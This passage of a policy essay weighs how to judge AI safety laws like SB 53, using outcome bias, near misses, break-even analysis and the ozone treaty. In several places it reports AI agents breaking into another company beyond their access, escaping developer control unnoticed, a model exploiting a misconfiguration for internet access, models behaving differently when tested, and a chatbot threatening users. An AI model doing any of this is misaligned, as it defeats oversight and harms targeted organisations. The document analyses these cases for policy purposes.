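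The classmate who loses makes the better decisions, because a black card is a reason to leave the unknown deck and a red card is a reason to stay. But of the 29 participants who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that classmate choose for them in future, and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in the first experiment whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Yet the seven had, on average, rated successes higher than failures, as had all four participants who believed they had ignored the outcomes. In the later experiments, a few people defended using the outcome. One seemed to treat luck as a skill, writing that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

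Baron and Hershey suggest that people apply a usually helpful rule too broadly, since bad results often do come from bad decisions. A bad result may also draw attention to the arguments against the decision. When they tested the second explanation, it helped to explain ratings of doctors' decisions but not of patients' decisions.

### Later experiments

These samples were small and consisted of students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people after preregistering their analysis. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

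Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Here *d* was 1.10 for the doctor's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, which are large effects. The 1988 figures for the same case were 0.53 and 0.21, but the comparison is rough because the 1988 students had seen both versions.

The newer participants also disagreed with the students about whether results should count. Their average answer was 4.3 on a scale where 5 meant that people should definitely take the outcome into account. Only 44 said that people should not, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the patient lived. Most people may think that results should count, but some participants may have taken "the outcome" to include the possible results, such as the 8 percent chance of death, which anyone ought to consider.

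Neither study included people who didn't know the result, so the experiments can't show whether success raises a decision's rating, failure lowers it, or both.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Aiyer and colleagues cite research showing that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one from which they can learn little. They also cite a study in which investment results affected people's trust in financial agents even though the results were due to chance alone. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* repeated an experiment in which chance results had changed how ethical people thought a decision was, and its main planned analysis did not reproduce the effect.

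Aiyer and colleagues cite findings that seniority weakens this bias in medicine, and that people show less of it when they consider the decision-maker's intentions before judging.

### When luck saves the project

Near misses especially mislead people who judge by results, because a bad decision can end harmlessly. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. The NASA staff rated the managers the same way, although luck had hidden the O-ring problem on early Shuttle flights.

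In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Some increase in confidence could be rational, since surviving a danger is mild evidence that it is small, but if their estimates had not changed, Bayes' rule can't account for the riskier choices.

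Similarly, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that hearing about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of the risk from hurricanes and lead them to take fewer precautions.

How people respond to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. The three researchers studied this in a 2012 paper whose summary Schneier quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. People who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks, while people who saw them as disasters that "almost happened" took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

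In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a house that survives a mudslide because some trees happened to stand in the way. Dillon calls this a "resilient" near miss if the owner concludes that the house is safe there, and a "vulnerable" one if the owner concludes that the mud nearly buried it.

An uneventful outcome does not always make people complacent, though. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon cites research showing that this false alarm had only a minor effect on their evacuation decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

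One can truthfully say that the intruders in the Hugging Face attack reached only five customer datasets, or that hundreds of AI agents broke into another company without their owner's knowledge. People who hear only the reassuring version will probably take fewer precautions, but that does not make the alarming version more accurate. Whether a catastrophe "almost happened" depends on how likely the attack was to get much worse, and we have no estimate of that.

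### Undeserved praise and undeserved blame

*Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* describes a set of experiments about public safety. Participants judged a dam manager who had decided to hold back excess water rather than release it. The experimenters varied how likely heavy rain was, which made the decision sound or unsound, and separately varied whether heavy rain came. They found strong evidence of outcome bias.

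A sound safety rule can likewise have a bad result, and a weak one a good result. Suppose a sound rule cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a weak rule leaves it at 10 percent. Someone who judges only by results praises either rule if no catastrophe has happened and condemns it if one has. The table gives the chance of wrongly condemning the sound rule and of wrongly praising the weak one.

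| Years in force | Chance of condemning the sound rule | Chance of praising the weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 30 | 26% | 4% |

A new rule is therefore much more likely to get undeserved praise than undeserved blame. California's SB 53, after eleven months, is still in that position. After thirty years, people will almost certainly have recognized a weak rule as weak, but they will also have condemned about a quarter of sound rules.

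In the preparedness paradox, people lose faith in a sound rule because nothing bad has happened. The roulette experiment suggests why this can happen even if people reward good results. Students rated a man's decision to take a sure $200 lower when they learned that the gamble he turned down would have won. A government that pays for a safety rule makes a similar choice, and voters who assume that nothing would have happened without the rule may rate its caution lower for the same reason. But the man found out how the gamble would have ended, while voters never learn what would have happened without the rule.

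Personal experience encourages the same assumption. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, points out that most people have never had a serious accident, which teaches them that precautions are unnecessary.

The bias might affect people's willingness to take precautions. Lewis and Simmons found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggest that the reason is outcome bias felt in advance. If this applies to disasters, people would be less willing to cut a risk from 90 percent to 80 than from 20 to 10. Both cuts would be equally likely to prevent the disaster, but after the first it would probably still happen.

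After a catastrophe, people would ask whether the rules needed to change and whether legislators had been wrong to adopt them. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the remaining risk was high, which would be a good reason to reconsider the rules. It would be much weaker evidence that the legislators had made a mistake, because they might have chosen the best rules available given what anyone knew at the time. An angry public is unlikely to distinguish between these two questions.

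### The case for judging by results

Baron and Hershey think a judge who doesn't know what risks a decision-maker saw can reasonably infer something from the outcome. Participants in their experiments knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, but that is rare in real life. If all we know is that a disaster happened, Baron and Hershey write, it is reasonable to start by suspecting bad decisions. Outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead whoever is judging them.

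People can also learn from outcomes when they face a series of similar decisions. Someone who draws a red card from a deck with an unknown mix of colors learns something about the deck, but they would learn nothing about an ordinary deck this way, because they already know that half its cards are red.

Judging people by results can also hold them accountable. Baron and Hershey point out that it is often hard to find out what someone knew, and that the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Punishing someone according to the harm they caused may also set a clearer precedent for others, even when we know what that person knew.

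This defence is strong when outcomes are frequent and effort is hard to see. Suppose a careful surgeon has complications in 5 percent of operations and a careless one in 15 percent, and patients can't tell them apart by watching. A surgeon who has had five complications in 100 operations is very probably careful, because a careful surgeon is about 160 times as likely to have that record as a careless one. A careless surgeon also knows that patients will soon be able to tell from the results.

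Outsiders can't watch AI companies' safety teams at work, so they may judge the companies by whether they have caused a catastrophe. But catastrophes are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of good safety work. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing one in a given year and a careless company has a 10 percent chance. The careful company will avoid a catastrophe that year 99 percent of the time, and the careless one 90 percent of the time, so a year without a catastrophe does little to distinguish them. For the same reason, it does little to show whether safety rules are effective or a country has just been lucky.

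A catastrophe would be more informative, since it would multiply the odds that the company was careless by ten. But if only one company in twenty is careless, a company that has just caused a catastrophe is still almost twice as likely to be careful as careless. The more investigators learned about what the company knew and did, the less the outcome would add.

Holding people accountable for results also gives them little incentive to prevent bad results that are rare. Suppose a manager can spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. Over five years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 95 percent with the safeguard and 90 percent without it. A board that rewards managers for avoiding catastrophes will reward one who skipped the safeguard almost as often, and that manager will also have saved the company $50 million.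 Making the company pay for the harm it causes would strengthen the incentive, but only up to the amount the company can afford.

When decisions turn out badly, Baron and Hershey recommend sometimes reviewing them from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. They also observe that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. But most bad decisions about rare catastrophes turn out well, so inquiries held only after disasters will miss nearly all of them. American nuclear regulators partly avoid this problem by also analysing near misses.

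## How can a safety rule be judged by the risk known when it was made?

When disasters are rare, what happens after a safety rule is adopted (the *ex post* evidence) is a poor guide to whether the rule was a good idea. The rule can instead be judged *ex ante*, on what its makers knew or could have found out when they adopted it.

An ex ante judgement compares the cost of a rule with the expected harm it removes. *Expected harm* is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 2 percent yearly chance of a $50 billion loss is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A rule that halves the chance removes $500 million of that harm each year, so it is worth having at $300 million a year but not at $700 million. Both judgements still hold if the disaster later happens.

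### A barge in New York harbour

Judges have used the same comparison to decide whether someone was careless. On 4 January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges at the Manhattan piers when six broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant, or bargee, had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

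In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the appeal court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand, writing the court's opinion, held that the owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (*B*) is less than the probability that a barge will break away (*P*) times the injury it will then cause (*L*).

Hand put no numbers into the formula, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose keeping a bargee on board costs $10 a day and a loose barge does $20,000 of damage. In a quiet harbour, where the chance of breaking loose is 1 in 10,000 a day, the expected harm is $2 a day and the bargee may go ashore. In a crowded harbour, where the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $20 a day and he should stay. Hand thought the wartime harbour was risky because crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. The court held that the owner should have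 had somebody aboard during working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand's test uses only the risk before the accident, but courts apply it only after one. Owners who left their barges unattended without an accident never had to defend that decision in court. A legislature can make the same comparison before anything goes wrong.

### What federal agencies calculate

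American federal agencies compare costs and benefits before they issue major regulations, using guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget called Circular A-4. The government revised the circular in 2023, then withdrew the revision in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 version (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

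The verdict on an AI rule could depend on which version of the circular an agency uses. The 2003 version tells agencies to focus on benefits to people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately. An AI-assisted pandemic would kill people everywhere, so the main benefit figure could leave out most of the deaths.

The versions also differ on the *discount rate*, which converts future benefits into today's money. The 2003 circular uses 7 and 3 percent, while the 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent. Preventing a $1 trillion loss 30 years from now is worth about $130 billion today at 7 percent, $410 billion at 3 percent and $600 billion at 1.7 percent. The rate hardly matters for a disaster that might happen next year. Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, thought that 1.7 percent was falsely precise and possibly too low, and that 3 percent might be easier to defend.

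Circular A-4 doesn't bind state legislatures, so California, New York and Illinois did not have to do this calculation. It would have been hard, because nobody knew the baseline risk. The circular suggests working backwards from the cost in such cases.

### Break-even analysis

A *break-even analysis* calculates how much a rule would have to reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs. This reduction is the rule's yearly cost divided by the size of the loss. The table shows it for an imaginary rule that costs $1 billion a year. The last two columns show how high the baseline risk must be for the rule to achieve that reduction.

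| Loss the rule guards against | Cut needed in the yearly chance | Baseline risk needed if the rule halves it | Baseline risk needed if the rule removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 percentage points | Impossible | Impossible |
| $10 billion | 10 points | 20% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 1 point | 2% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 points | 0.2% | 1% |

In the first row, the rule would pay for itself only if it always prevented a disaster that was otherwise certain to happen every year. In the third, it could pay for itself by halving a risk of 2 percent. A sceptic who calls that rule unnecessary can therefore make the specific claim that the baseline risk was below 2 percent.

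Preventing a catastrophe that barely meets California's definition would not justify an expensive law. American studies commonly value a life at $6 million to $7 million, so 51 deaths come to about $350 million. If a law cost $1 billion a year and prevented one such event every year, its costs would still exceed its benefits, so it would have to prevent much larger disasters or be much cheaper.

SB 53 is probably much cheaper, since it mainly requires companies to publish plans, follow them and report incidents. If a law like that cost $20 million a year, another invented figure, it would break even by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 2 percentage points, or of a $100 billion loss by 0.02 percentage points.

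### Counterterrorism after 2001

Counterterrorism spending, like AI regulation, aims to prevent events that rarely happen. Mueller and Stewart (2014) judged it with a break-even analysis in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*.

They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism a decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than before them. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 45 percent, and that the extra spending cut it by another 50 percent. They calculated how many attacks a year there would have to be without any counterterrorism for the extra spending to break even.

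| Size of attack | Estimated loss | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

Mueller and Stewart thought these numbers implausibly high. They counted 54 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States, with 19 deaths in total. But the FBI's counterterrorism work cost only $3 billion a year. If it cut the risk by 90 percent, it would pay for itself by stopping one attack on the scale of 2001 every 60 years. They acknowledged that some people might find this plausible.

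The quiet years could also mean that the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were few plots even in the months and years after September 2001, before the new measures were effectively in place. That is useful evidence about the baseline risk, though the public was unusually watchful at the time.

Their verdict depends most on the bottom row of the table. One nuclear attack every 33 years would justify the whole $75 billion, but they consider such an attack very unlikely. Decades without one would be only weak evidence for their view, since a risk of 3 percent a year leaves a 54 percent chance of no attack in 20 years.

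They also assume that governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. They cite a study of shopping centres in which encouraging people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances cost more and cut it by 15 percent. Likewise, an AI law should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what companies' earlier safety policies removed.

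### When forecasts disagree

To judge whether a break-even figure is plausible, we need some idea of the real risk, and estimates for AI differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events), and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

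The Anthropic researcher put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, which implies a yearly risk roughly 200 times the superforecasters' figure. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, which may explain some of the difference.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates should not guide policy. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that a well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, so the estimates are personal judgements.

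Break-even analysis makes this less of a problem, because people who disagree about a probability can still agree about a rule. Suppose a sceptic puts the yearly risk of a $100 billion AI disaster at 0.1 percent, and a worried observer puts it at 10 percent. A $1 billion rule that halves the risk is worth its cost only if the risk is at least 2 percent, so only the worried observer should support it. A $20 million rule that halves the risk is worth its cost if the risk is at least 0.04 percent, so both should support it. The disagreement matters only when the break-even risk lies between the two estimates, and for cheap rules it often lies below both.

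Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can estimate how likely a disaster is until someone has thought of it. Many AI disasters may be ones nobody has imagined, and analysts who rely only on past experience will leave these out.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and that insurance underwriters should then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta. In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, repeating the process gives better estimates than relying on past disasters alone, under certain assumptions about its costs. The process can also calm exaggerated fears, because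 some disasters look much less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

Insurance premiums also imply probabilities. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated that a typical premium of $9,541 for terrorism cover on a $303 million property implied a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. But the government had agreed to help insurers with terrorism losses, so the premium may have left out part of the risk. Insurers could study decades of terrorist attacks, and they would have no such record for AI catastrophes.

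### When the imagined loss is enormous

If a loss is large enough, almost any rule seems worth its cost. Valuing eight billion lives at $7 million each gives $56,000 trillion. Even at the superforecasters' low estimate of about 0.005 percent a year, the expected harm from extinction by AI would be nearly $3 trillion a year. A $1 billion rule would pay for itself by removing less than a two-thousandth of the risk. People who also count future generations reach far larger figures.

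In 2011, Mueller and Stewart criticised American security officials for a cruder version of this reasoning. The Department of Homeland Security had often given possible targets up to 80 points for their vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A spectacular target that nobody would attack could therefore rank above a modest one that somebody was certain to attack. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the loss would have corrected that mistake, but it doesn't help when the loss is so large that the product is huge even if the chance is tiny.

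Legislators can still compare rules that address the same disaster, because the potential loss is the same for each. Suppose one rule costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, while another costs $100 million a year and cuts it by 0.05. The cheaper rule removes five times as much risk per dollar, so it should be adopted first, whatever value anyone puts on human survival.

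The argument also assumes that the rule lowers the risk. With a loss of $56,000 trillion, a rule that cut the yearly chance of disaster by one in a billion would be worth $56 million a year, but a rule that raised it by the same amount would do $56 million of harm a year, and nobody could tell the two rules apart. A supporter therefore has to explain how the rule would prevent the disaster, and can't rely on how terrible the disaster would be.

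### What outcomes can still teach

Outcomes still matter when a rule is judged by the risk known when it was made, because they are part of what people know when they make the next decision. This answers critics who might object that officials who are never judged by results can excuse every failure as bad luck and every waste of money as prudence.

US counterterrorism spending could have been reasonable given the risk known in 2001 but excessive by 2011. After the attacks of September 2001, intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States, and New York's mayor expected dozens more attacks over several years. Mueller and Stewart found the government's hasty spending understandable. But by 2005 the FBI and other agencies had not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country.

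The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can't show that California was right to pass SB 53 in September 2025, because the legislature could not have known about it. But the attack is evidence about whether to keep or strengthen the law now.

Outcomes can also show that an agency habitually exaggerates risks. Suppose it puts the risk of each of 100 dangers at 1 percent a year. If the dangers are independent, about one should strike each year on average, and the chance of ten years without any would be about 1 in 23,000. Such a run would not refute any single estimate, but it would make the agency's judgement look very poor. This test works only if the agency records its estimates at the time, since officials recalling them later may adjust them to fit what happened.

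### How much evidence should a rule need?

In 2024, a year before he signed SB 53, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill called SB 1047. In his veto message he called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some dangers, partly because companies decide what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens.

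They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. That is a reason to be wary of such calls from AI companies, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Industries have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small, and those cases are less well known.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A *substantive* rule limits what companies may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, while a *process* rule governs how they do it, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.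 In February 2025 they credited the European Union with nine of the 15 and the United States with one, a national AI safety institute. California has since put some of the others into law through SB 53.

Casper and colleagues consider the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible, partly because the big companies had already promised to do much of what the rules would require. But if companies were already doing it, the rules would change little. The benefit comes mainly from companies that would otherwise have stopped these practices or never started them. Companies also have a reason not to write down dangers unless the law requires it, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the documents in court.

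A 2024 article by 17 researchers, which Casper and colleagues criticise, called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies. That position leaves room for process rules based on less evidence. The investor Martin Casado went further, opposing any departure from existing regulation until researchers understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

Michael Kratsios, who led technology policy for President Trump's transition team, had earlier supported rules that address "specific and identifiable risks", a phrase from a memo quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024). The Center, which argues for regulation, answers that people can sometimes foresee a disaster even if nothing like it has happened before. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 after more than a century of quiet,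 and the FBI had information in 2001 that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft.

Those examples were chosen with hindsight, and a list of first-time disasters that people predicted but that never happened would be much longer. But they show that "identifiable" can mean two things. It can mean that the disaster has happened before, which would rule out preventing the first one. Or it can mean that somebody can describe how the disaster would happen and point to signs of it, as the geologists could with earthquakes and a growing bulge on the mountain. It is fair to require AI rules to address risks that are identifiable in the second sense. The risk of AI agents escaping their developer's control now meets that test, although fifty deaths from such an escape is still a guess.

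### Preparing for harm instead of predicting it

Narayanan and Kapoor want less effort spent on predicting AI disasters and more on *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since somebody asking for a persuasive email could be a marketer or a fraudster. They therefore want the main defences placed where the harm would occur, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails or checks on people who buy the materials for a biological weapon.

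Many of these defences are worth having however dangerous AI turns out to be, because human criminals also send fraudulent emails. That makes them easier to justify in advance than rules that help only if a disputed forecast is right. But the right amount to spend on them still depends on how likely the harm is. Resilience also helps less with a disaster from which there is no recovery.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to notice badly behaved systems early, because a system has to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The Hugging Face attack weakens that argument, since nobody gave the agents access to another company's computers and OpenAI did not know for days that they had taken it. But the attack supports their view that potential targets need better defences.

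Their general outlook differs from that of Casper and colleagues, but both want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and make companies more transparent. Evidence can be worth gathering even for people who doubt the danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology causes an average of $50 billion of harm a year, and a 90 percent chance that it causes none. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so a strict rule that costs $10 billion a year and removes all of it is not worth adopting yet. But if reporting requirements would reveal whether the danger is real, there is a 10 percent chance that they would lead the government to adopt the strict rule, for a net gain of $40 billion a year. The information is therefore worth about $4 billion a year on average, and reporting requirements would probably cost far less than that.

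### What a mistaken rule costs

A mistaken rule can cost much more than companies spend complying with it. If a rule that costs companies $1 billion also delays a medicine that would have saved 1,000 lives, valuing those lives at $7 million each adds $7 billion to the cost. A break-even analysis that leaves out such costs gives the wrong answer.

A rule can also move a danger somewhere else. Airport security checks after 2001 led some people to drive on short journeys instead of flying, and driving is much more dangerous. One study that Mueller and Stewart cite estimated that this caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. Mueller and Stewart counted 200 to 300 deaths a year worldwide from attacks by Islamist extremists outside war zones. That comparison doesn't prove that the checks caused more deaths than they prevented, because the attacks happened with security in place. But an assessment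 of the checks should include the road deaths, which a count of prevented hijackings would miss.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar fear about rules that restrict powerful AI to a few companies. If many services then relied on the same model, one flaw could expose all of them. Models that refused to look for security flaws would be less useful to the people repairing software, while determined attackers could train their own. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the models' dangers. They also object that a liberal government should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That loss of freedom is hard to value in dollars.

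The break-even figure should also account for uncertainty about whether a rule helps or harms. Suppose a $1 billion rule has a 90 percent chance of cutting the yearly risk of a $100 billion loss by 1 percentage point, and a 10 percent chance of raising it by 2 points. The average cut is 0.7 points, so the rule is no longer worth its cost, even though it would probably reduce the risk.

Governments can repeal a mistaken rule but cannot undo a catastrophe, which is a reason to accept some rules that may prove unnecessary. That reason is weaker if rules tend to stay in place after the evidence has changed. Much of the Y2K spending was probably excessive, but governments closed their programmes within months of 1 January 2000. Counterterrorism had no such date, and its budgets were still high a decade after the September 11 attacks.

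## What evidence would separate rules that work from rules that were not needed?

A government deciding whether to keep an AI safety law needs to know whether the law has made a difference. An observation can help only if it is more probable under one explanation than under another. Years without a catastrophe are about equally probable whether the rules work or were not needed, so the government needs other evidence.

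The two explanations imply different baseline risks. If the rules work, some catastrophes would have happened without them, and careful investigators should occasionally find one that a safeguard prevented. If the rules were not needed, there are no such cases to find. To credit a law, investigators would have to establish that an attack or an escape was on course to cause serious harm, that a safeguard stopped it, that nothing else would have, and that the company would not have had the safeguard without the law.

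Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators would document a case of a rule preventing a catastrophe in 30 percent of years if the rules are effective, 2 percent if they are unnecessary (because investigators sometimes misjudge a harmless event) and 5 percent if we have merely been lucky. If we start by considering these three explanations equally likely, one documented case would raise the probability that the rules are effective from 33 to 81 percent and cut the probability that they are unnecessary to 5 percent. A year in which investigators searched and found nothing would lower the probability that the rules are effective to 27 percent and raise the probability that they are unnecessary to 37 percent. Supporters of a law who would cite a documented case as evidence for it therefore have to accept that a fruitless search weakens their case.

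### Switching a safeguard off

Nobody can rerun 2026 without SB 53, but engineers can give a model the same task with and without a safeguard. Programmers tested for Y2K faults in a similar way, by setting computers' clocks forward.

OpenAI has run tests of this sort since the Hugging Face attack. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, states that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack, judging by those tests. The company also took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the attack and planted decoy targets around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the decoys in 56 percent of these tests when run without the public safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

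These results are better evidence than the quiet months since July, because they would have come out differently if the safeguards and the new training had done nothing. They also indicate that a law requiring companies to use their public safeguards on internal tests too would probably have stopped a real attack. SB 53 was in force and did not have that effect.

But OpenAI designed and marked the tests itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review for governments by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore not do so elsewhere. If OpenAI had run 50 decoy tests, seeing no attempts would still be compatible with a rate of up to 6 percent, by the rule of three. And a safeguard that stops break-ins prevents a catastrophe only if some of those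 break-ins would have led to one.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (November 2026) reports a case from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In July, OpenAI had taken days to learn that its agents had escaped, so its monitoring had clearly improved. But nobody knows what the model would have done with the access, and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring because of the July attack.

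### Comparing companies

Another approach is to compare companies that a law covers with those it doesn't. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company earning $510 million probably isn't much more dangerous than one earning $490 million. If companies just above the line behaved much more safely than those just below it, the law would be the most likely reason. Economists often use arbitrary cut-offs this way.

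The method needs many companies near the law's size threshold, and only a few companies in the world train models large enough for the law to cover. Spillover would also blur the comparison, as it did for Y2K. Since none of these companies has caused a catastrophe, researchers would have to compare a more common outcome, such as how many hours a company takes to notice that an agent has left its test environment.

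The dates when duties begin may be more useful than the revenue threshold. Suppose detection times at the same companies dropped soon after New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and again when outside audits begin in Illinois a year later, but barely changed in between. That pattern would be more likely if the laws mattered than if they didn't. Someone would have to start recording detection times before January 2027, and companies would have to let outsiders check them.

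### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, is the best example of a rule shown to have prevented harm. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone.

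CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives up that oxygen atom to a loose one and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else binds it.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The chemists' models had not predicted this "ozone hole" because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Some scientists thought the hole might instead have come from a change in winds that lifted ozone-poor air from below, or from nitrogen compounds that the sun produces when it is unusually active.

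All three theories could explain low ozone, but they predicted different levels of other gases inside the hole, so scientists could test them against each other. In September 1987 a research aircraft flew into the hole. Chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, rose steeply just where ozone fell. Nitrogen compounds were scarce, whereas the solar theory implied they would be plentiful, and measurements of other gases showed no sign of air rising from below.

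Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and later tightened it until rich countries had to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996. Scientists could check whether it was working by sampling air around the world. Methyl chloroform, a solvent that lasts about five years in the air, disappeared quickly, while CFC-12, which lasts about a century, has declined slowly. The total chlorine from such gases in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and has fallen since. If something other than the treaty had caused the decline, the gases would be unlikely to have fallen at the rates chemists expected from an end to production.

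Scientists also estimated what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet light in northern summers more than doubled by 2060. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) estimated that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

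These "world avoided" figures depend on the assumed 3 percent growth, which nobody could observe. Consumers had started to avoid spray cans in the 1970s, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, so companies might have cut production somewhat without a treaty. But CFCs last so long that chlorine in the air would have kept rising for decades even if production had stopped growing. A sceptic can reasonably dispute the 67 percent figure, but not that the treaty prevented serious damage.

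The table sets out what made this possible, and how much of it exists for AI.

| What scientists had for ozone | What exists for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A mechanism worked out step by step, from spray can to lost ozone | Good evidence of how agents escape, but no agreed account of how an escape leads to mass deaths |
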